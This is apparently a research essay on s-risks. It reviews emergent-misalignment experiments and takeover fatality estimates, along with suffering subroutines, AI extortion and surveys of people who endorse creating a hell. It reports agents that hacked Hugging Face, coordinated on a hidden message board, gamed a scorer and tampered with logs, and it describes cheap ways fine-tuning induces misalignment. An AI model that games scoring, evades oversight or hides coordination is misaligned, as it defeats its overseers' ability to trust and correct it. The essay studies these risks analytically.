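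Nadaf tested whether such a representation causes emergent misalignment or only accompanies it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning on bad data, Nadaf found a small set of directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. The directions were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment selects something already present in the model, though it comes from one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the effect may not be specific to misalignment.

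### How small a change is enough

In 2025, Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause the effect. By Wang and colleagues' account, they reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In models with 14 billion, changing a single table of parameters was enough. The change was the simplest kind possible, the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a square table 5,120 entries wide, specifying such a change takes 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up about 20 kilobytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the whole model. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

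Training a model to behave badly on only one subject is harder than training it to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to give bad advice on a single topic, but that general malice is a more stable and efficient solution. A related post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. To produce them, the researchers had to add a constraint that preserved the model's behaviour on other subjects. In terms of the bits argument, a partly bad goal can take more bits to specify than a thoroughly bad one.

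Making a model misaligned may not require changing it at all. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models eight examples of bad advice before asking an unrelated question. When the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of answers were misaligned if the examples were financial advice and 33.8% if they were sports advice. When the same text appeared as documents, the rates were 0.7% and 1.0%. This is how a pointer should work, because the models saw what bad advice looks like in both formats, but only the demonstrations implied that they should imitate whoever gave it.

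But the pointer leads to a character whose values differ from -*V*. Wang and colleagues describe the toxic persona's answers as those of a comically evil character. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control. Even the calls to eradicate humanity describe extinction rather than a future of suffering. Stories contain many villains who want money, power or revenge, and few who want to maximise suffering across the universe. A pointer to that goal would have to be longer, though the 400-character description suggests that it needn't be very long.

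### Where the finding stands in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein ran one of the largest replications, with over a million answers from GPT-4o and 12 open models. Training on insecure code again made GPT-4o misaligned, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both of their training runs. Across all the models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). Models that were better aligned beforehand also worsened more.

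The researchers consider this misalignment avoidable. In five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping the training early prevented it, even though the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became misaligned. This is reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data and tests it regularly, but it doesn't help against someone who wants a malicious model and keeps training.

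The low success rate with open models seems to contradict the results from models with 14 billion parameters. The training data may explain much of the difference, since most of those results came from training on bad advice instead of code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which insecure code never misaligned a model with 32 billion parameters, while bad medical advice did so about 42% of the time.

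Nadaf also failed to reproduce the control result that made the original finding striking. In his tests, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. At this scale, then, the implied intention had no visible effect on what the models wrote. The expected difference did appear in the first step of training, but it was small.

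Misalignment is hard to measure reliably. Most studies use another language model to grade the answers, and the result can change with the grader, the pass mark and the questions. A model that has only become less capable may also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to address these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a second model on the same requests with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers were the cause. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, which we would not expect if they had all taken on a single evil character.

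Emergent misalignment is a real effect, but it depends on the model and the data, and researchers still disagree about its cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some of the evidence that it isn't random. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

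### Whether good values could come by default

If training on human text makes evil values easy to select, it should also make good values easy to select. The commenter who raised alignment by default with Ruthenis expected AI trained on human data to reach general intelligence before any other kind of AI, and thought the strong form of the orthogonality thesis might not hold for such systems. People might then be unable to give them arbitrary goals, which would make hell harder to create, whether deliberately or by accident.

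The experiments support half of this. Language models learn a great deal about human values without anyone specifying them, and Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions before fine-tuning. But it had already been trained to be a helpful assistant, so its good behaviour didn't come from human text alone. The other half looks wrong, at least for malice, because a few thousand bad examples, and sometimes only eight, can redirect a model.

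Nobody has directly compared how much training it takes to give a model good values and bad ones. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and about 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Making the model misaligned had taken far more examples. In a training set of 6,000, at least a quarter had to be bad when the examples were health advice, and three quarters when they were code. This suggests that good behaviour takes far fewer examples to teach, but GPT-4o was well behaved before it was made misaligned, and returning to old behaviour is probably easier than learning something new.

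Another experiment gives reason for caution about such quick recoveries. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The difference in length had produced most of the apparent recovery. Wang and colleagues used different data, so their result may still hold.

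If partly trained AIs resemble human characters, we should reconsider Ruthenis's assumption that weak tools almost never lead to a hell. Unlike an AI with a random goal, a human-like character cares what happens to people, whether it wants to help or harm them. The experiments weaken the argument that the probability of a hell from weak tools must be negligible, though they don't show how high it is. They also suggest that a good outcome from weak tools is more likely than Ruthenis assumed.

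### Malicious answers and malicious goals

None of these models is known to have had a stable goal of causing harm. GPT-4o answered normally most of the time even after training on insecure code. An agent that consistently wanted people to suffer would either pursue that in every conversation or hide it, and these models did neither. They also didn't resist correction as Bostrom expects an agent protecting its goals to do. Nadaf found that editing a misaligned model's parameters didn't remove the misalignment, but that is a limit of the editing method and not evidence that the model was defending itself. Writing a villain's lines also doesn't give a model the power to carry them out.

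A real incident gives some evidence about what more capable systems pursue. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions.

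Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, gives more detail in a summary with the same title. About 1,200 agents, running in separate environments, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

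The agents were after a good score, or at least the appearance of one, and Hugging Face was in the way. This looks like neither a random goal nor an evil character. According to the version of the report on LessWrong, one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, so at least one of them could recognise that it was wrong. The evidence is limited because investigators had to infer the motives from what the agents wrote and did, and a commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for giving them access on restrictive terms. But nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents wanted anyone to suffer.

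Cheating and malice may still be connected. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks gave no misaligned answers in their main test, but it deceived people more often and sabotaged oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active.

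## Suffering that no one has to specify

An AI much more powerful than the agents that broke into Hugging Face could cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing something else, just as those agents caused damage. Ruthenis's premise that an AI with near-random preferences kills everyone quickly and painlessly doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the people alive when the AI takes over, not minds the AI creates afterwards or animals on other planets.

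DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. An *incidental* s-risk is a side effect of an agent pursuing some other goal. In an *agential* s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, either because it wants suffering or because suffering is useful to it. A *natural* s-risk arises without any agent involved. The argument about bits covers only suffering maximisers, which are one source of agential s-risks.

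### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares defends part of the premise in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that doesn't care at all about humans or other sentient life. Such an AI can achieve almost any goal faster or better with more energy, and living things contain energy. Soares argues that it can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. He is responding to the common suggestion that the AI would leave Earth alone because the sun and the asteroids have so much more to offer. The AI could also kill everyone by surrounding the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth.

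People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first to kill people than to watch them forever. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around.

This is a good case that an indifferent AI would kill people, but not that it would do so painlessly. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects humans to fight back, and thinks the likely result is either relatively few deaths or extinction. A war of extermination would be horrible, but a few terrible years for eight billion people would still involve less suffering than the rest of human history. Ruthenis could therefore drop the word "painlessly" and keep the conclusion, because it matters much more whether everyone dies.

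### How little an AI would need to care

Christiano replied to Soares that killing everyone would gain an AI very little, perhaps between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. To spare people, it would mainly have to slow its industrial expansion enough to keep Earth habitable, which he guesses would delay it by about a month, or roughly one part in 10^11 of ten billion years. Because the sacrifice is so small, even a very weak preference about humans could decide what happens to them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well.

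He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. But he thinks total indifference is a less likely cause than wars between AIs, killings during the takeover, or an AI whose goals for people or for Earth are incompatible with human survival.

Soares believes that making an AI care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to replace humans with optimised imitations, which he counts as death. Whether the imitations can feel anything matters a great deal for Ruthenis's argument, because a universe of imitation people who suffer would be a hell even if every real human had died quickly.

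Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives rough numbers for the dispute. Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He also gives a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were racing each other. Together, these figures imply a 68% chance (85% × 80%) that a small motivation exists and is enough. After adding other causes of death, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 25% + 75% × 35%, or about half.

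These notes are speculative, and one commenter puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt also defines death broadly, to include altering people without their consent in ways they would consider at least as bad as dying, so some of the people he counts as dead could be in a hell.

If Christiano is right, many AIs with poorly aimed goals would leave people alive, but they might not treat them well. In the discussion of Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, a commenter asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness couldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. The commenter thought they might, for selfish reasons, prefer the AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied that he had only been arguing against complete indifference, and that an AI could well have preferences about humans that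 conflict with what humans want. But he doesn't think misaligned AI accounts for most s-risk, and he isn't sure that misalignment makes s-risks more likely. He sees little reason for training to produce spite, because spite wouldn't help an AI earn rewards. The commenter suggested that spite might develop if AIs trained against each other or if developers tried to teach them a sense of justice.

Even a cruel preference so weak that it affected only a trillionth of the minds in an AI's future could cause astronomical suffering. If the AI settled ten million galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and every star supported 10^25 minds, a trillionth of the total would be 10^31 minds. Unlike the routes below, this route requires some information about suffering, but training on human text could supply that. As a commenter put it in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*,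 values inherited from humans could fall anywhere between Buddha's and Stalin's.

### Workers and simulations that can suffer

An AI could also kill everyone and then fill the universe with suffering for purely practical reasons. Sotala and Gloor describe "suffering subroutines", sentient parts of a larger system that feel pain while doing its work. Many kinds of animals have something like pain, which suggests pain may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. A superintelligence that needed robots or software workers might give them pain if that was the most efficient way to control them.

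The AI might have less use for its workers' happiness. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs, and wanted to stay in control, might not want them to build up anything of their own. The workers could then have bad experiences and hardly any good ones. If *H* is zero, this future is worse than extinction at any exchange rate. Strictly, one miserable worker in a universe of paperclips is enough to make it a hell, so the important question is how many there would be.

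Simulations could have the same effect. To predict how people behave, an AI might model them in such detail that the models are conscious, then delete them when it has its answer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent life arises, including generations of animals that starve or get eaten. Removing their pain would take effort and might make the results less accurate. DiGiovanni compares this to experiments on animals today.

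Very little of this would be enough for an s-risk. A billionth of one star's capacity could support 10^16 minds, about 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

An AI that cares about humans could still ignore the suffering of minds that aren't sufficiently human-like, according to Sotala and Gloor. Even a classical utilitarian AI might use suffering workers to save time. Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in colonising space. If designing painless workers took a year, about 3 × 10^21 lives would be lost. If one unhappy life cancels out one happy life, the AI would accept up to that many miserable workers rather than wait.

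The main doubt is whether such processes would be conscious, which philosophers haven't settled. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering would probably run huge numbers of them. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would happen much less often.

Efficient systems may not need pain either. Evolution could only modify the nervous systems it already had, but an engineer can start from scratch. A thermostat corrects the temperature, presumably without feeling anything. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that never suffer and are motivated by differences between degrees of bliss. Pain may therefore be avoidable, but an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid it unless the alternative used no more resources.

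Factory farming is the closest precedent. By DiGiovanni's figures, the number of land animals killed each year for meat rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, although hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. Factory farming also supports the more hopeful view. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are lazy rather than evil, and that the desire for efficiency would end factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals. By the same reasoning, an AI's workers would suffer only if suffering workers were the most efficient.

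The risk from simulations is harder to dismiss on grounds of efficiency, because a detailed simulation of a suffering animal may have to reproduce whatever makes the animal suffer. An AI could still get most of its answers from coarser models, just as a weather forecast doesn't track every molecule. The risk then depends on how often the AI needs a detailed simulation.

### Wild animals on other planets

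Natural s-risks can arise without anyone building anything. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and animals on other planets may too. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens doesn't mean these planets have no sentient animals.

A civilisation that could help these animals might not care about them, or might prefer to spend its resources on itself or leave nature undisturbed. It might also worry about making things worse, though this should become less of an obstacle as forecasting improves. People already have ways to help some wild animals, such as vaccines, but rarely use them.

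People could also spread wild animal suffering by making other planets habitable and stocking them with wildlife, or by sending out microbes that evolve into animals. DiGiovanni counts this as an incidental s-risk, because the suffering is a side effect of someone's plan. On average, each planet would repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history.

Wild-animal suffering can be astronomical only if animals live on a great many planets, and nobody knows whether they do. The motive for spreading them also seems weak. Anyone who just wanted more minds could create digital ones, so only people who specifically valued natural life would have a reason to seed planets with it.

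This route does little to weaken Ruthenis's premise about near-random goals. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't breed wildlife, and it would turn any animals it reached into paperclips, which would end their suffering. Wild-animal suffering is a bigger problem in futures where an AI has learned to respect human wishes, including the wish to leave nature alone. Animals that already exist elsewhere would also go on suffering if humanity died out. Leaving them alone may therefore be an s-risk, but it doesn't make a future worse than extinction, whereas seeding new planets with wildlife could.

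### Conflict and extortion

Some agents might create suffering on purpose without valuing it, because it gives them power over others. According to DiGiovanni, AIs that fail to reach a compromise might use suffering as a tactic. Each would have been better off with a deal, but rational agents can still fail to make one, as human governments do when they go to war. They may misjudge each other's strength, or have no way to guarantee that they will keep their promises. Companies that train their AIs separately might also give them incompatible ideas of fairness. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 galaxies. If one insists on at least 50 because equal shares are fair, and the other insists on at least 70 because it did most of the work, no division satisfies both.

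Torture would not impress a paperclip maximiser, so suffering works as a tactic only against someone who cares about it. In the case of an aligned AI, extortion could go like this:

1. Designers install *V* in an AI, and others find out.
2. A second AI, whose goal is to make paperclips, wants some of the first AI's resources.
3. The second AI works out which outcome *V* ranks lowest for the money, meaning the most damage by the standards of *V* for each unit of resources spent. This is likely to involve intense suffering.
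4. The second AI commits itself to creating that outcome unless the first AI gives it what it wants.
5. The first AI either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the second AI may carry out the threat.

The second AI's own goal doesn't need to contain any information about suffering, because the AI uses *V* as a guide. The threat works only because the first AI's designers succeeded at alignment. Sotala and Gloor warn of a similar problem with backup goals that take over if an AI's main goal fails a safety check. If the backup goal is to reduce suffering, rival AIs have a reason to create suffering to control that AI.

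Extortion also doesn't fit the sum over three ranges of tool strength, because the sum uses one value of *B* for the whole world. Here one project's tools exceeded *K*, another's fell far short of it, and neither AI would have created a hell on its own.

It isn't clear that rational agents would carry out such threats. Once the first AI has refused, creating the suffering uses up resources and gains the second AI nothing. An AI might still be able to bind itself in advance and prove it, perhaps by showing its source code, or it might want to keep a reputation for carrying out its threats. Suppose the extortioner gains *x* if the victim pays, loses *c* if it has to carry out the threat, and expects the victim to pay with probability *q*. The threat is worth making if

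*qx* > (1 - *q*)*c*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/(*x* + *c*)

If an extortioner gains 99 when the victim gives in and loses 1 when it carries out the threat, the threat is worth making whenever the victim has more than a 1% chance of giving in. The extortioner could therefore gain on average even if nearly all its threats failed and ended in suffering.

The natural defence is a policy of never giving in. If the extortioner is certain that the victim will stick to it, *q* is zero and the threat is pointless. But the extortioner has to know about the policy and believe it before committing to the threat. If the victim has committed to refusing and the extortioner to punishing refusal, the suffering happens even though neither wanted it. Some researchers study whether programs that can read each other's code could reliably cooperate, which would make such mistakes less likely.

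Greenblatt lists threats as one reason an AI, or someone paying it, might do things to humans that are worse than killing them. He thinks AIs are unlikely to have active reasons to harm people, and he sees no obvious reason for anybody to target a powerless group of humans. His view is less reassuring if humans have an aligned AI on their side, because others could then hurt them to put pressure on it.

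### Giving extortioners a harmless target

DiGiovanni mentions surrogate goals as a possible remedy. Designers give an AI an additional preference so that extortioners threaten something harmless. For example, they could make it hate gold pyramids of one exact size. An extortioner could then threaten to build pyramids instead of torturing anyone. If the AI refused to give in, the extortioner would only build useless pyramids. Surrogate goals are meant to distract other agents, unlike the decoy *W* in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, which was meant to distract an AI whose own goal had flipped.

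The extortioner loses nothing by this as long as the new threat works as well as the old one. Surrogate goals are therefore a safe Pareto improvement, a way of delegating decisions that gives everyone a result they prefer to what would otherwise have happened.

The main difficulty is convincing the extortioner. The designers don't care about pyramids, and the extortioner may know that they added the preference as a trick. If it suspects that the AI would ignore a threat to build pyramids, it will go back to threatening torture. But if the AI's aversion to pyramids is too strong, it will give in more often than before and lose resources that could have done some good. The AI has to respond to both kinds of threat in almost exactly the same way, without using many resources to guard against pyramids when no one is threatening it. Today's training methods can't shape preferences this precisely,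 as the experiments with insecure code showed.

How much the extortioner loses by carrying out the threat also matters. If building pyramids loses the extortioner 0.01 instead of 1, then by the formula above the threat is worth making even if the chance that the AI gives in is about 1 in 10,000. A surrogate would therefore attract many more extortioners if they lost much less by carrying out threats against it. Nobody would suffer when they carried out their threats, but the AI might keep losing resources to them.

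### How much of the argument about bits survives

Incidental suffering can make *h*₁, the probability of a hell when tools are weak, much larger than Ruthenis assumes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI's workers or simulations could suffer and, if they could, a 10% chance that an indifferent AI would run them on an astronomical scale. These guesses make *h*₁ 2%. In the original example, *B* has a 49.5% chance of falling below the dangerous range, so the probability that tools are weak and a hell follows is 49.5% × 2%, or about 1%. That is as high as the probability of a deliberate hell in the example, and about 200 times that of an accidental one.

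A more complicated *V* now makes a hell more likely, so the complexity of human values does not protect against suffering that nobody has to specify. If *K* rises from 10,000 bits to 15,000, *B* falls below the dangerous range 74.5% of the time, and the probability of a hell from incidental suffering rises to about 1.5%.

The argument still limits the chance that weak tools will produce a suffering maximiser, which could cause far more suffering than an indifferent AI. If an indifferent AI's workers took up a millionth of its resources and suffered as intensely as a maximiser's victims, its universe would contain a millionth of the suffering. Someone who cares about the expected amount of suffering could therefore accept all the figures above and still worry mainly about suffering maximisers. But nobody can work out the probability of an s-risk from the length of *V*.

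Extortion falls between the two. An extortioner doesn't value suffering, but it has a reason to threaten the worst outcome it can cause. If it carried out the threat, the suffering could be as dense as under a suffering maximiser for as long as that lasted.

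## Who chooses the goal once the tools work

Extortion takes at least two powerful agents, but a single agent can create a hell if it wants people to suffer. When *B* is above *K*, the tools install a cruel goal as reliably as a kind one. The probability of a hell is then *h*₃, which depends on who controls the tools and what they ask for. The 2% in the earlier examples was a guess. Counting bits can't improve that guess, but history, opinion surveys and the ways people gain power provide some evidence.

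### What people might ask for

Ruthenis thinks it would be unsafe to impose the wishes of most people, or most groups, on the whole future. Devout states might think billions of unbelievers deserve to suffer forever, and xenophobic ones would exterminate their enemies. Less than a century ago, even most countries that considered themselves progressive would have got rid of minorities they now protect. Ruthenis suspects that well-meaning people today would do something similarly monstrous to billionaires or rapists.

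Most of these crimes would not create a hell. A regime that murdered an entire people and then gave everybody else long and happy lives would have committed one of the worst acts in history, but most versions of *V* would still rank its future above extinction. A hell requires either a wish for lasting torment, as in religious punishment, or a willingness to ignore torment on a vast scale. Ruthenis gives "human chauvinism" as an example of the latter. Someone who wants the best for humanity might leave out animals, AIs, aliens and uploads (human minds running on computers). That person could order a paradise for humans that depends on the labour of suffering digital minds.

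Many people have no settled wishes about the far future. Ruthenis expects that if they had to produce some on the spot, the result would be incoherent and worse than annihilation. A commenter objected that an incoherent wish isn't a goal an AI can pursue. The Taliban, for example, want unbelievers to suffer but also want them to convert. The commenter thought an AI would need a good process for working out what such people want, and that without one everybody would probably die. Ruthenis answered that an AI under full control would do what its owner asked, in the way the owner imagined it, even if the request was incoherent. The commenter had said this might happen in unusual cases, such as an order to maintain American military supremacy, but Ruthenis thinks governments would use the technology mainly for such orders.

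This answer follows from the definition of solved alignment, but the definition doesn't determine which part of a wish the AI should carry out when two parts contradict each other. A fanatic with contradictory wishes might therefore get mass conversion instead of mass torment.

*The Case Against AI Alignment* (2022) goes further and argues that nobody should develop alignment techniques. It accepts that an unaligned AI would probably kill all humans and perhaps all other life, but argues that most of the people who might end up with the techniques would do something far worse. Ruthenis doesn't go that far and thinks the politics could still go right. In 2022, few organisations seemed likely to build a general AI, people hostile to altruism didn't control them, and Ruthenis knew of no powerful anti-altruistic group that took alignment seriously.

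### Fanatics and sadists

In 2020, Althaus and Tobias Baumann warned of the long-term danger from malevolent people, those with strong traits such as psychopathy and sadism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) adds a second group, fanatics, whom it defines by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence and opposed violence.

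The two groups overlap but aren't the same. The serial killer Ted Bundy had no real ideology, and many fanatics will die for their cause, which a selfish person wouldn't do. But the leaders of fanatical movements, such as Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, have nearly always had malevolent traits as well. Both groups are unusual because they may value other people's suffering for its own sake. A dictator who is merely greedy has no reason to mistreat workers once machines do all the work better, but a sadist still has one.

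The essay attributes 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69% of the total, to fanatical actors, and counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The numbers depend on judgement calls, such as splitting the Second World War into three events. Deaths are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a hell, because the dead no longer suffer. North Korea, for example, has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of its 26 million inhabitants live in misery.

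The researchers focus on deliberate killing because it shows what people want. Disease and hunger have caused far more deaths, but better technology has made both rarer. A civilisation that could control nearly everything would suffer few accidents, so conditions there would mostly reflect the wishes of whoever was in charge. This is plausible for disease and hunger, but less convincing for suffering workers and simulations, which an indifferent ruler might keep creating by accident or neglect however good the technology was.

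The same essay estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, about 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. The estimate relies mostly on surveys of support for ideological violence, and it could change a great deal depending on the cut-off for counting someone as a fanatic. Supporting violence is also very different from wanting anyone to suffer forever.

### How many people say they would create a hell

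In a small pilot survey, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. The researcher who ran the survey reported this in an online comment without giving the sample size, so it is weak evidence on its own.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a larger follow-up with 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers kept only 1,084 of them. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or gave percentages that made no sense together, such as saying that 60% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever.

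The main measure counted only participants who gave three consistent answers. They had to agree that people should create a hell for evildoers if none existed. They had to choose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, from a list that began with "not at all". They also had to say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this fate. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so belief in a religious hell can't be the only explanation.

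The extra conditions greatly reduced the percentages. In Pakistan, 51% of the participants who remained agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also condemned at least 1% of humanity. The pilot's 22% came from a single question, so it should be compared with the 18–20% of American and British participants who agreed with the corresponding statement in the larger survey. Neither result shows that a fifth of people firmly want to build a hell.

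Even the stricter figures may be too high. Paid online participants often hurry, and the researchers suspect that some read the question as a vote for or against evil people. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks. The samples also weren't representative. Among Americans recruited through one website, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% through another. A stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar but slightly milder results.

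The answers are hard to dismiss, even though hardly anyone who ticked the box would torture a stranger by hand. The researchers point out that giving an order to a sufficiently powerful AI might feel much like filling in a survey. The crew of the *Enola Gay* probably couldn't have killed the people of Hiroshima one at a time, but they could drop the bomb.

Agreement with the statement about hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are real but weak. Differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers (0.25 squared). Many people who endorsed a hell presumably just had strong feelings about justice.

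Whether their world would count as a hell here depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Suppose an AI tormented 1% of people forever and gave everyone else a good life. Only someone who thinks that 99 good lives can't make up for one of endless agony would consider that world worse than extinction. A quarter of participants put the share of people who deserve torment at 7% or more, which would leave at most about 13 happy people for each victim.

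### From a wish to control of an AI

A wish matters only if the person who has it gets control. Let *s* be the share of people who want a hell, and let *k* be how likely each of them is to gain control compared with anyone else. Let *f* be the share who would go through with it. Then

*h*₃ = *f* × *ks* / (*ks* + 1 - *s*)

If *k* is 1, power goes to a random person and *h*₃ equals *fs*. The values in the next table are invented, except the 12%, which comes from the lower group of countries in the survey.

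| Share who want a hell (*s*) | Relative chance of gaining control (*k*) | Share who go through with it (*f*) | *h*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 | 100% | 12% |
| 12% | 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 12% | 5 | 10% | 4.1% |
| 12% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% | 4.6% |

The original guess of 2% is consistent with a random draw if one in six of the people who say they want a hell would really create it. Nobody has measured *f*, and most of the political argument is about *k*.

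Ruthenis thinks *k* is well above 1, because people rise to power by showing ruthlessness or extreme patriotism and trampling on others. The history of coups gives this some support. Most fanatics who came to power, including Lenin and Mao, used violence. Their certainty makes them willing to try, and their followers may die for them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that AI could make coups easier and less bloody by replacing soldiers with skilled manipulation. This would attract plotters who aren't fanatics, so fanatics' advantage might shrink even as coups became more common. The essay considers the danger especially acute in the United States, where a few companies have the most advanced AI and some of their leaders have shown erratic judgement.

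Other evidence suggests that *k* is below 1. Fanatics make enemies of potential allies, including other fanatics, and dogma leads them into mistakes. Nazi Germany lost many of its best physicists and dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which contributed to the failure of its nuclear programme. The essay classifies only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), and together they produce about 0.5% of the world's income. They have little chance of building the most powerful AI first, though they might steal it. A fanatic inside a leading company or government would avoid most of these disadvantages.

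The people who do the technical work might also refuse to install a terrible goal. Ruthenis mocked the hope that a heroic engineer would secretly substitute a better one, noting that Russia's oligarchs and security chiefs had good reasons to remove their president in March 2022 and did nothing. A commenter objected that a coup requires many people to trust each other when each could gain by informing on the rest, while one or two engineers might be able to change an AI's goal alone. Ruthenis replied that about a dozen people would probably see the goal at different stages, and a separate team would check it. The commenter answered that a government couldn't compete with the best private laboratories if it selected its researchers for loyalty.

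Both could be right, depending on how well the project guards its AI. Strong security stops any engineer, kind or cruel, from overriding the people in charge. This is good if those people have decent goals, but otherwise it removes one of the last ways to stop them.

### Whether cruel wishes would last

Several comments on Ruthenis's essay imply a much lower value of *f*. One commenter found the scenario too dark, arguing that most humans want good things to happen to humanity in the abstract and that torture gives nobody an advantage over a rival with a superintelligent AI. Ruthenis agreed that torture offers no competitive advantage but said that plenty of people sincerely want terrible things to happen to groups they hate. The same person can wish humanity well and make an exception for murderers, and the survey suggests that such exceptions are common.

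Another commenter thought people are vicious mostly when they feel threatened, and that the owner of an aligned AI wouldn't feel threatened for long and would give up almost nothing by being generous. Ruthenis objected that if the AI became powerful very quickly, its owner might choose a permanent goal before having time to mellow. Althaus agrees that contests for status could become more common as scarcity disappears. He also expects people to argue less about practical matters such as jobs and more about basic values, where fanaticism does the most damage.

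The desire for revenge doesn't always depend on fear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler. Hitler died in 1945 and is no threat to him. Sapolsky insists he would never act on the fantasy, but this is partly because his scientific work has changed how he thinks about blame.

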